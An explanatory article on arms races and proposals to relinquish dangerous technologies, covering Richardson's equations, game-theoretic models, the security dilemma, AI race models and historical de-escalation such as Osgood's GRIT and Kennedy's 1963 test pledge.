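# Arms races in emerging technologies and proposals to relinquish them

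## What are arms races and relinquishment?

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up or improves its weapons largely because the other does. Britain and Germany competed this way over battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union did so over nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War. Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology, or the pursuit of certain knowledge, because it is too dangerous. This sense of the word comes largely from a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, but the idea of holding back a dangerous invention is much older. States outlawed explosive bullets in 1868, and by 1899 their delegates were debating bombs dropped from balloons.

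Arms races and relinquishment are linked because rivals often race to build weapons that they would all be safer without. A state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbour into arming too, which political scientists call the security dilemma, and neither wants to be the first to stop.

### When competition becomes an arms race

The arms race became a familiar idea in the late 19th century, as Britain and its European rivals built warships against one another. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined it as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Under this definition, a buildup is part of a race only if it responds to the other side. A state may instead order ships to keep its shipyards busy, or because it thinks it needs them whatever anyone else does. The United States Navy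 grew through the 1880s and 1890s without apparent reference to any other fleet, so Huntington did not count that as a race. He also denied that many powers could be in one "general" arms race, arguing that what looks like one is either no race at all or a set of separate rivalries between pairs.

His list had thirteen races, beginning with the Anglo-French naval rivalry of 1840. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor added a table of how they had ended: five in war, three in an arms control agreement and four by petering out, with the Soviet-American race still running. Such tallies need some caution, because the table says the Anglo-German naval race petered out in 1912, two years before the countries went to war.

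Other scholars define arms races by a numerical threshold. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) relies on a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, who required abnormal growth in the military spending of two roughly comparable rivals. Such spending has historically grown 4 to 5 percent a year, but in an arms race the rate exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. Military AI fell far short of this standard: one estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. That estimate is now old, so the conclusion may no longer hold. Wallace's definition also considers only spending. Huntington's includes improvements in quality, so two states that each hurried to automate their weapons because the other was doing so would be in an arms race regardless of how much they spent. The 2021 article partly acknowledges this when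 it describes a possible "arms race in speed".

Commercial and scientific competition involves the same hurry as an arms race and much of the same secrecy, but the consequences of losing are different. A company that falls behind loses sales and a scientist loses credit for a discovery, while the public usually gains from the contest. A state that falls behind in weapons fears attack, and if its rival matches every step, both end up poorer and no safer. A government can also force competing companies to pause, but no authority can do that to states. For example, after high-speed trading programs contributed to sudden market crashes, financial regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast.

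The two kinds of competition merge when a technology is dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military or harmful purposes. The European Union's list of dual-use goods that need an export licence ranges from computers, electronics and lasers to nuclear materials, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. AI is a current example. Companies develop image recognition to sell to other companies, and an army can use much the same software to sort pictures from a drone. A government that sees a rival's companies pull ahead cannot tell how much of their lead will reach the rival's army, and it has reason to assume the worst, so it backs its own companies. Even if nobody has ordered any weapons, the competition for customers then follows the action and reaction of an arms race.

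Because the boundary is this soft, calling a rivalry an arms race can have effects of its own. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington foreign-policy institute CEPA, treats most declarations of an "arms race" as rhetoric meant to win bigger budgets or attack incumbents. Contributors to an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) warn that talk of an AI race can be self-fulfilling because it narrows the choices politicians think they have. Both points seem right, but neither shows that the rivalry is imaginary.

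### How far a ban can reach

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, and disarmament goes further by removing the weapons. The two rest on different beliefs about why wars start, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *The Foundations of Arms Control*, a course text by Daase and Kuhn from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, describes supporters of arms control as seeing the danger in instability, above all when striking first brings an advantage. They want a steady balance, and in extreme cases would even let one side build up its weapons to restore it. Supporters of disarmament believe that weapons and arms races themselves cause war, so even balanced arsenals are dangerous.

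Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* quotes the scholar Hedley Bull's classic description of arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy". Relinquishment is broader, because a single laboratory or a whole scientific field can relinquish something without a treaty and before there is a weapon to control.

States can agree to restrict a weapon at any stage from development to use, and a ban on use alone restricts them least. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war but, as the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out, left states free to develop, produce and stockpile them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the Protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it. The ban therefore relied on the stockpiles it allowed, because states held back in large part for fear of retaliation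 in kind.

A ban on deployment allows a state to own a weapon but not to put it in place. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans its parties from stationing weapons of mass destruction in space but not from keeping warheads on the ground.

Bans on development go back further. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, commits its members never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to the United Nations disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

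Even that convention does not ban research. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* notes that the word does not appear in its first article, which bans germs and toxins of a kind, or in an amount, that no peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, could justify. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) concludes that whether work is allowed depends on its purpose, whatever the technique, so a laboratory may study a dangerous pathogen to make a vaccine. A ban on research itself would prohibit that study. It would stop a weapon at the earliest stage, but it would also block more harmless and useful work than a ban at a later stage, which is why people with no interest in weapons resist such proposals.

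The reach of a ban does not by itself determine whether it holds. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a think-tank study of attempts at arms control since antiquity, found that complete and simple prohibitions, such as those on gas and blinding lasers, have generally lasted better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on submarine warfare and on the bombing of cities, which allowed some uses, collapsed in wartime.

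### Four questions for any proposal

A proposal to relinquish a technology has to specify what is given up, and it can fail by being vague or by being precise about the wrong thing. The 1899 Hague declaration prohibited projectiles filled with poison gas but didn't mention canisters, so Germany used canisters to release gas in its early attacks of the First World War. General-purpose technologies are harder to give up entirely. A soldier can follow a rule of "no gas", but CNAS compares "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century. Giving up particular uses of AI looks more promising, provided that states can specify those uses.

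A state can relinquish a technology alone, in a bargain with a rival, or through a treaty among many states. Acting alone is quickest, and a state that does so usually hopes its rival will follow, but critics reply that the rival may take advantage instead. Daase and Kuhn note that outsiders often cannot tell whether such a state is sincere, has run into technical or financial difficulty, or is trying to hold an opponent back until its own programme catches up. Yet they also credit unilateral steps with opening the way to many later negotiations. A treaty among many states does little if the weapon's producers refuse to join, however many others ratify it.

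Relinquishment can be temporary or permanent. A moratorium halts an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Parties give up less under a moratorium than under a permanent ban, and it can serve as a trial run for one. Russia and the United States each declared a moratorium on nuclear testing around the end of the Cold War, and the 1996 test-ban treaty later included the same restraint. States can also withdraw from treaties meant to be permanent. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew from the treaty against landmines after Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed their view of the risk.

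Even after signing an agreement, each party may gain by cheating while the rest comply, so each wants a way to check on the others. This checking is called verification. It can be easy for large objects. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, perhaps because its parties assumed that they could see one another's battleships under construction. Software is very hard to verify, since a state could change it as soon as the inspectors had left.

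The choice of what to limit depends partly on what the parties can verify. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, although the actual concern was nuclear warheads, because a missile is easier to observe than its payload. The parties gave up more than they needed to so that they could check each other's compliance.

### Why timing is hard

An emerging technology is one still in development, whose uses and dangers are not yet settled. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015) defines it by five attributes: radical novelty, fast growth, some coherence over time, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity about how it will turn out. Military lists are looser. According to EUNPDC eLearning's *Introduction to Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, they usually include six to fourteen technologies, from hypersonic missiles, which some forces already have, to quantum computing,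 which is still at an early stage.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the dilemma this creates, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still redirect it easily but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, people have invested in the technology, formed habits around it and come to depend on it for their living, so change is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Lawyers also describe a pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) restates for AI: legal institutions move more slowly than the technology, so the period when change is easy may end before they act.

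Both halves of the problem are worse for weapons. Early on, nobody knows how useful or how horrible a new weapon will be. The world understood the horror of poison gas and nuclear weapons only after armies had used them, and governments are reluctant to give up a weapon that might prove decisive. Later, the entrenched interests include armed services that rely on the weapon, and each side keeps its arsenal because the other has one. The one real advantage of acting early is that no general has to give up a weapon already in his plans. Limits at this early stage, which specialists call preventive arms control, are rare. CNAS concludes that early bans work best when they specify a purpose, as the ban on lasers intended to blind does, and omit technical details that may be out of date within a few years.

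Control may still be possible, and Collingridge proposed remedies. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, recounts several, including keeping multiple technical options open and favouring many small units over a few huge ones, so that mistakes can be corrected. A moratorium fits that advice better than a permanent ban because those who impose it can lift it if the fear proves groundless.

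The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many hazards well, particularly where a new product does harm through a familiar mechanism (a novel engine still emits known pollutants) or where safety can be built into a small number of facilities. Fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined for decades. The article finds control much harder where the danger depends on how people and governments respond to an innovation, or where the capability is diffuse and poorly defined. Arms races belong to this harder group because the danger depends on what the rival does next, so success with smog and aircraft is weak evidence that states can stop a weapon in time. The article also finds that societies have handled the risks of research itself comparatively well, which is more encouraging for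 anyone who wants to intervene at the laboratory stage.

### Who has called for restraint

Proposals to slow or renounce dangerous technologies have come mainly from three kinds of organisation, with overlapping but different fears. Peace researchers and scientists' movements worry most about war between great powers, including war by miscalculation. The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, is the model for the movements, and the Frankfurt institute where Daase and Kuhn work is an example of a peace research organisation. Environmental groups fear irreversible damage to health and nature that spreads before anyone understands it. Some environmental thinkers even suggest that it might be more responsible to stop innovating and share existing technology more fairly, a position that Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible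 stagnation* disputes. Disarmament campaigns focus on the people whom weapons injure. They changed governments' minds about landmines by documenting civilian suffering, but failed to do the same for armed drones in the 2010s. Arms Control Association's *The Challenges of Emerging Technologies* reports that they now oppose autonomous weapons, arguing that such machines may be unable to tell a combatant from a bystander.

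## Why do rivals race?

Most organisations that call for restraint assume that rivals arm because they fear each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, expressed that assumption in equations that are still the simplest account of how two countries can end up in a ruinous race even though neither plans to attack.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson treated the arms of two countries as quantities, x and y, which change over time:

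dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. The term ky represents fear. The more arms the rival has, the faster the first country builds, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax represents the fatigue and expense of keeping up existing forces, which slow the growth. The constant g represents the first country's grievances. If g is positive, the country arms even against a defenceless neighbour, and if g is negative, it is content. For the second country, l measures fear, b fatigue and h grievance. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* calls the fatigue terms "internal brakes".

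The race settles down if ab > kl, that is, if the product of the two fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the two fear coefficients. If k = l = 1, g = h = 10 and a = b = 2, then ab is 4 and kl is 1, and both countries end up with 10 units of arms wherever they started. At that level, fear and grievance push each country's arms up by 20 units a year, and fatigue pulls them down by 20. If fatigue weakens to a = b = 0.8, ab falls to 0.64. At 10 units each, the upward push is still 20 but the pull is only 8, and the difference widens as the arsenals grow. Two countries that start with no arms have about 86 units each after five years and about 320 after ten.

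The stability condition does not include grievances. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, considers a case where both countries are content but their fears outweigh their brakes. With g = h = −10 and the weak brakes above, the two countries balance at 50 units each. Below that level they disarm, and above it they race, even though neither wants anything from the other. Richardson concluded that much of what people attribute to aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. The equations also imply that disarmament alone does not last. If both countries scrap all their arms but keep their grievances, they start to rearm at once, at the rates g and h. If only one disarms, its fear of the other soon makes it build again.

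Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and plotted each year's rise against the level of spending. The four points fell almost on a straight line, as the equations require. The slope implied that fear exceeded fatigue by about 0.73 a year, well inside the unstable range. The line reached zero growth at about £195 million. Richardson took this to be the amount of military spending that goodwill between the two alliances, which he measured by trade, could have offset. On this reading, spending in 1909 was about £4 million too high for a stable peace.

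This evidence is weaker than it looks. It rests on only four points, and Richardson had to assume that the two alliances were equally fearful and equally burdened. Adding the budgets together also hides whether each alliance was reacting to the other. The total would have followed the same line if each had ignored the enemy and raised its budget each year by 73 percent of whatever it already spent above £97.5 million, which by Huntington's definition would not have been an arms race.

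Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. In that version, arms levels always settle, because a country that has caught up loses its reason to build more. He thought it inadequate because arms races do occur. In his original equations, a race escalates without limit only if at least one country wants more arms than its rival, not just as many.

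### When restraint is a gamble

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Game theory assumes that governments reason about their choices and know that their rivals do too. Two games have dominated the discussion of arms races. With suitable payoffs, they differ only in which of two outcomes a government likes best.

| What happens | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the assurance game |
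|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it brings 2 instead of 0. So both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

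In the assurance game, each government prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, including having the weapon to itself. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls this game the stag hunt, after Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Each would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit, but a hunter who stays at his post while another leaves gets nothing.

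Whether to hold back then depends on how much a government trusts its rival to do the same. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4p on average, because it is worth 4 if the rival holds back and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p > 2 + p, or p is more than two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 70 percent holds back, while one with the same preferences that puts it at 60 percent races.

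Doubts of this kind reinforce themselves. Jervis points out that when a hunter voices suspicion of the others, they expect him to leave and become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to go. Governments also have a reason for doubt that hunters lack, because they cannot bind their successors. Even a rival that sincerely favours peace today may have different leaders in ten years. Once both sides are racing, neither gains by stopping alone, so mutual racing is an equilibrium. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that this holds even in a model where two countries would both gain from a monitored pause in AI development and could afford the monitoring.

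People who disagree about whether rivals can give up a weapon often implicitly disagree about which game the rivals are playing. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough for a government to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence makes a race more likely, because a government that knows its rival is holding back can race unopposed. Restraint then requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or the prospect of dealing with each other for a long time. Jervis notes that if the same two players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, the prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt, because a player who cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. This works less well if the weapon is so decisive that the winner would never need its rival's cooperation again.

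Governments sometimes write this reasoning down. In 1903 a British army memorandum ranked possible outcomes of a railway contest with Russia near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both powers built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but if Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. As Jervis observes, it never mentioned the possibility that neither power would build.

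### The security dilemma

A government's doubts about its rival matter more because it often cannot protect itself without alarming others. This is the security dilemma, which householders avoid because bars on their windows worry only burglars. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a large navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that it could only be meant for attack. He wrote that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half right, because Germany did aim its navy at Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade were to the British navy in any quarrel.

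Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions, one of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. A state can wait to see what its neighbour does, and can safely ignore a modest buildup, when defence is easier. When attack is easier, waiting is dangerous, and a state that expects war has reason to strike first. The assurance game gives a rough estimate of the effect. A government needs to be only 50 percent confident that its rival will show restraint if good defences raise the payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 1, but about 89 percent confident if a successful surprise attack lowers that payoff to −6.

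The other condition is whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress cannot move, so a state that spends its money on fortresses shows that it wants to keep what it has, while buying warships gives no such reassurance. The worst combination is when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, because a peaceful state then has to buy the same arms as an aggressor, and its neighbours cannot tell which it is. (The physicist Mark Gubrud later applied similar reasoning to military nanotechnology.) If defence has the advantage and the weapons look different, peaceful states have little reason to race.

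A state's vulnerability also depends on its location and on how much it thinks it can safely lose. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could watch upheavals on the Continent and act once an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared that revolutions abroad would set off others at home, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. The central question in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was whether the United States could let the Soviet Union take a lead and still be safe. Opponents of the programme believed it could. Supporters, in a passage that Jervis quotes, disagreed: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

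Governments have to guess which side an emerging technology will favour. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect advanced AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would put a country's nuclear deterrent at risk. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this. But a state that believes its deterrent is at risk has a reason to act early in a crisis, even if the forecast is wrong, so the dilemma can worsen years before anyone knows who was right.

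### Pressure from inside

Armed services, companies and laboratories have reasons to favor arming besides the threat from a rival, and a frightening rival helps them get money. Jervis notes that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes a government value arms for their own sake, and easier when pressing needs at home make arms seem expensive.

Richardson's equations can represent this, since anything that makes arms politically easier to acquire weakens a country's brake. In the stable example, both countries settled at 10 units. If the first country's brake weakens from 2 to 0.8, the race still settles, because ab (1.6) is still greater than kl (1), but at 50 units for the first country and 30 for the second. The second country has tripled its arms because of lobbying in the first. Its leaders would naturally see the first country's buildup as aggression, and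 the first country's lobbyists could then cite the second's 30 units as proof that they had been right.

The best-known case of a military service overestimating a rival is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, recounted in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would think themselves hopelessly behind and give way. The United States Air Force, already inclined to believe the worst, privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and when it learned the true numbers in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

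The United States had therefore been ahead. Yet it kept building after the estimate was corrected, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 of the missiles. Misjudging the rival can explain the rush up to 1961, but not the twenty-five-fold increase afterwards. Some of that increase may have been intended to create a force large enough to survive an attack. It also fits the view that a programme backed by factories, bases and a military service is hard to stop once its original reason has gone.

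Scientists have raced against exaggerated rivals too. Many who worked on the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the danger seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Later, laboratories within the same country competed. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, which vied with Los Alamos to have its designs chosen.

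The mix of motives is different for AI because private companies lead the work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a growing coalition of defence contractors and AI companies that are partnering to build military applications. These companies compete with commercial rivals as well as a foreign one, and they may give national interests less weight than a government would. Companies can also present their own interests as the nation's. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

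The foreign threat can still be real. Germany did have a nuclear programme, and the Soviet Union did eventually build a great many missiles. But domestic pressure biases a government's estimate of its rival, usually upwards, and makes the government slow to act on better estimates.

### Races to invent something

In Richardson's model, countries accumulate weapons they already know how to make. In a race to develop a new technology, one side can finish first, and the technology may harm everyone, including its maker. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test. A state in such a race has to decide how much time to spend on calculations like these while a rival may be catching up.

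*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. If the project fails, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

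The maximum μ expresses how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 2, the widest possible difference in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. For that value, the formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
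| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, a race is safer when the teams are friendlier, and more dangerous when there are many teams rather than two. More surprisingly, it is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team without this information cannot tell whether a risk is worth taking, but once it learns that it is weak, it has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it sacrifices safety to stay ahead.

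If skill matters less and the teams are not bitter enemies, though, the risk can be lower when every team knows about all the others than when each knows only about itself. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42 percent with public knowledge and 56 percent with private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that, in general, information raises the risk, and they suggest that teams in a race with high enmity might do better to keep their progress secret. They also suggest building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

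Emery-Xu and colleagues used most of this set-up for a race between two states, but dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins, because luck matters in research. If the two scores are p and q, the first state wins with probability exp(mp) / (exp(mp) + exp(mq)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of half a point gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning at m = 1 and more than 99 percent at m = 10. The earlier model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

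This change reverses the advice about openness for a large class of races. In both papers, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability. The papers differ on whether also seeing the rival's progress makes the race safer. In an example with high enmity (0.9) and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, it is safer. States that can see they are far apart in capability compete less, and states that are close gain little by cutting corners if luck may decide the race anyway.

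The disagreement is about how predictable the research is, which can change during a single race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast when they would have a bomb. If the later model is right, openness between rivals does the most good in the early, uncertain years and can become dangerous near the end, when each side most wants to know what the other has. Openness also creates a separate problem for inspectors, because information that reassures a rival may show it where to strike.

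In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can also cause one, as they might with a dangerous pathogen, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

The historical cases in the paper are less convincing than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the space race as a dangerous contest between close rivals whose progress was public, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case where concealment avoided a race. But the space race carried little risk of the kind of disaster the model covers, one that would affect everyone. They also cite the missile gap as an example of a state taking risks because it thought it was behind, but that was a race to build more missiles, and its main danger was war.

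Related models suggest that the distance between rivals matters as much as what they know. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, if it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the same work, a wider gap between bitter enemies means more risk. *The IAEA Solution* explores a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without outside enforcement, but when the prize for being first is large, it works only for some sizes of gap. None of these models is backed by data on actual disasters, so their value is in showing which assumptions the advice depends on.

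### Do arms races lead to war?

A race can be wasteful without being dangerous. Political scientists have counted cases to try to settle whether arms races end in war. The most striking count is in *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979), which examined 99 serious disputes between states. Wallace calculated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute, then multiplied the two rates to get an index that was meant to be high only if both sides had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82 percent), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

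The result mattered politically because the United States was then debating whether to accept the SALT II treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers. It also drew heavy criticism. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce the index, and one objection was that a very rapid buildup by one state might raise the index even if the other had hardly armed. Much of the evidence came from the two world wars, because Wallace had counted each pair of enemies in them separately. In Diehl's own test of disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, 3 of the 13 disputes with an arms race led to war (23 percent), compared with 9 of the 73 without one (12 percent). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

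Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the argument by combining the critics' measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link to war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and remained so when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. In one of her comparisons, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 percent), against 17 of 204 others (8 percent). War was about three times as likely after an arms race, but most of those disputes still ended without it. According to a review by Emery-Xu and colleagues, she found no such increase for nuclear buildups.

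Sample's numbers look like the best of the three, but they do not show that arms races cause wars. States that expect to fight have reason to arm, so both the race and the war may come from the same quarrel. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to her by asking for research to determine whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Because the counts start from disputes, they also include a long rivalry with many crises many times and omit races that never produced a serious dispute. Richardson had noticed that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929, which also weakens the idea that races lead to war.

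Some theorists have argued that an arms race can keep the peace. In a model by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, two states that build enough weapons reach a point where neither dares to attack, because the other could retaliate. If they then disarm, they can pass back through a dangerous zone in which a first strike might succeed. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique of their work, finds that the results depend on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like. The warning about careless disarmament is still useful for deciding the order in which rivals give up weapons, but it is a poor reason to build more of them.

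### Does the name make it worse?

The Bennett School contributors object that talk of an AI race can be self-fulfilling, which makes sense in the assurance game. If a government restrains itself when it is 70 percent confident that its rival will do the same, but races at 60 percent, it can be pushed into racing when the rival's politicians declare that they are in a race and mean to win, even if it learns nothing new about the rival's weapons.

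Rendall and colleagues (2026) think something like this is happening between the United States and China. In 2024 a commission advising the American Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. Yet China did not appear to Rendall and colleagues to be set on a race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking one.

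The objection to calling a contest an arms race is strongest where both sides would prefer restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival has reason to race whatever anyone calls the contest, and a government that keeps quiet about a real buildup may fall behind. Programmes also matter at least as much as words. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, on his blog, the engineer Eric Drexler warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Even a government that never used the phrase "arms race" would have to explain its new laboratories and data centres to a rival that had reason to doubt the explanation.

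## How have rivals wound down a race?

Two governments can both want to stop racing and still carry on, because each is afraid to go first. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood described how one of them might go first without risking much. He called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

### Osgood's method

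Osgood saw hope in the arms race itself, because each side responded so readily to the other that a conciliatory step might also be returned. "Every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction," he told a Harvard student group, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961).

Richardson's equations support him in one case, where two contented countries race out of fear when each has more than 50 units of arms but disarm when each has less. If they are racing at 52 units each and one cuts to 47 on its own, the total falls below 100 and both eventually disarm. In the meantime, the country that cut first is tempted to rebuild a little because its rival still has more. Such a cut does not last if both countries have real grievances.

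Under GRIT, a state publicly announces a small step, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites its rival to respond. It then takes the step whatever the reply. This is a unilateral initiative, an act of restraint that a state takes without prior agreement in the hope that its rival will respond. Osgood's rules, reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), require the state to continue for a considerable time, even if tension rises elsewhere. Its steps should cover science, trade, law and culture as well as weapons, and the rival should be unable to predict the next one. The state accepts bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

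The first step has to be big enough for the rival to notice and small enough to leave the state that takes it secure. Bunn (2023) explains in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that Osgood advised against asking for a specific concession in return, because a suspicious rival would probably think it was being asked to give up too much. If the rival does something warlike instead, the state responds firmly enough to show that its resolve has not weakened, but leaves room to continue the process. It keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. According to Bidgood, when Osgood revised his rules in 1980, he put much more weight on protecting the state that goes first from a rival that cheats.

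Critics doubted that small steps would lead to large ones. Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, points out that the stakes rise with each round, and so does the temptation to cheat. A rival that cooperates on cultural exchanges may not cooperate on missiles. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, written soon after the 1963 test ban, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz thought the strategy assumed that American and Soviet societies were becoming more alike. He saw the Cold War as a conflict of national interests that goodwill would not resolve. He also expected workers in arms factories to fear for their jobs.

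### Kennedy's initiative, 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 without a treaty. In 1961, around the time the Berlin Wall went up, the Soviet Union resumed testing on what Time's *Foreign Relations* called "a monster scale".

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy tried again, promising that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," Kennedy (1963) said in *American University Commencement*. He also asked Americans to re-examine their own attitudes towards the Soviet Union, so the promise came with the kind of peaceful policy statement that Osgood had recommended.

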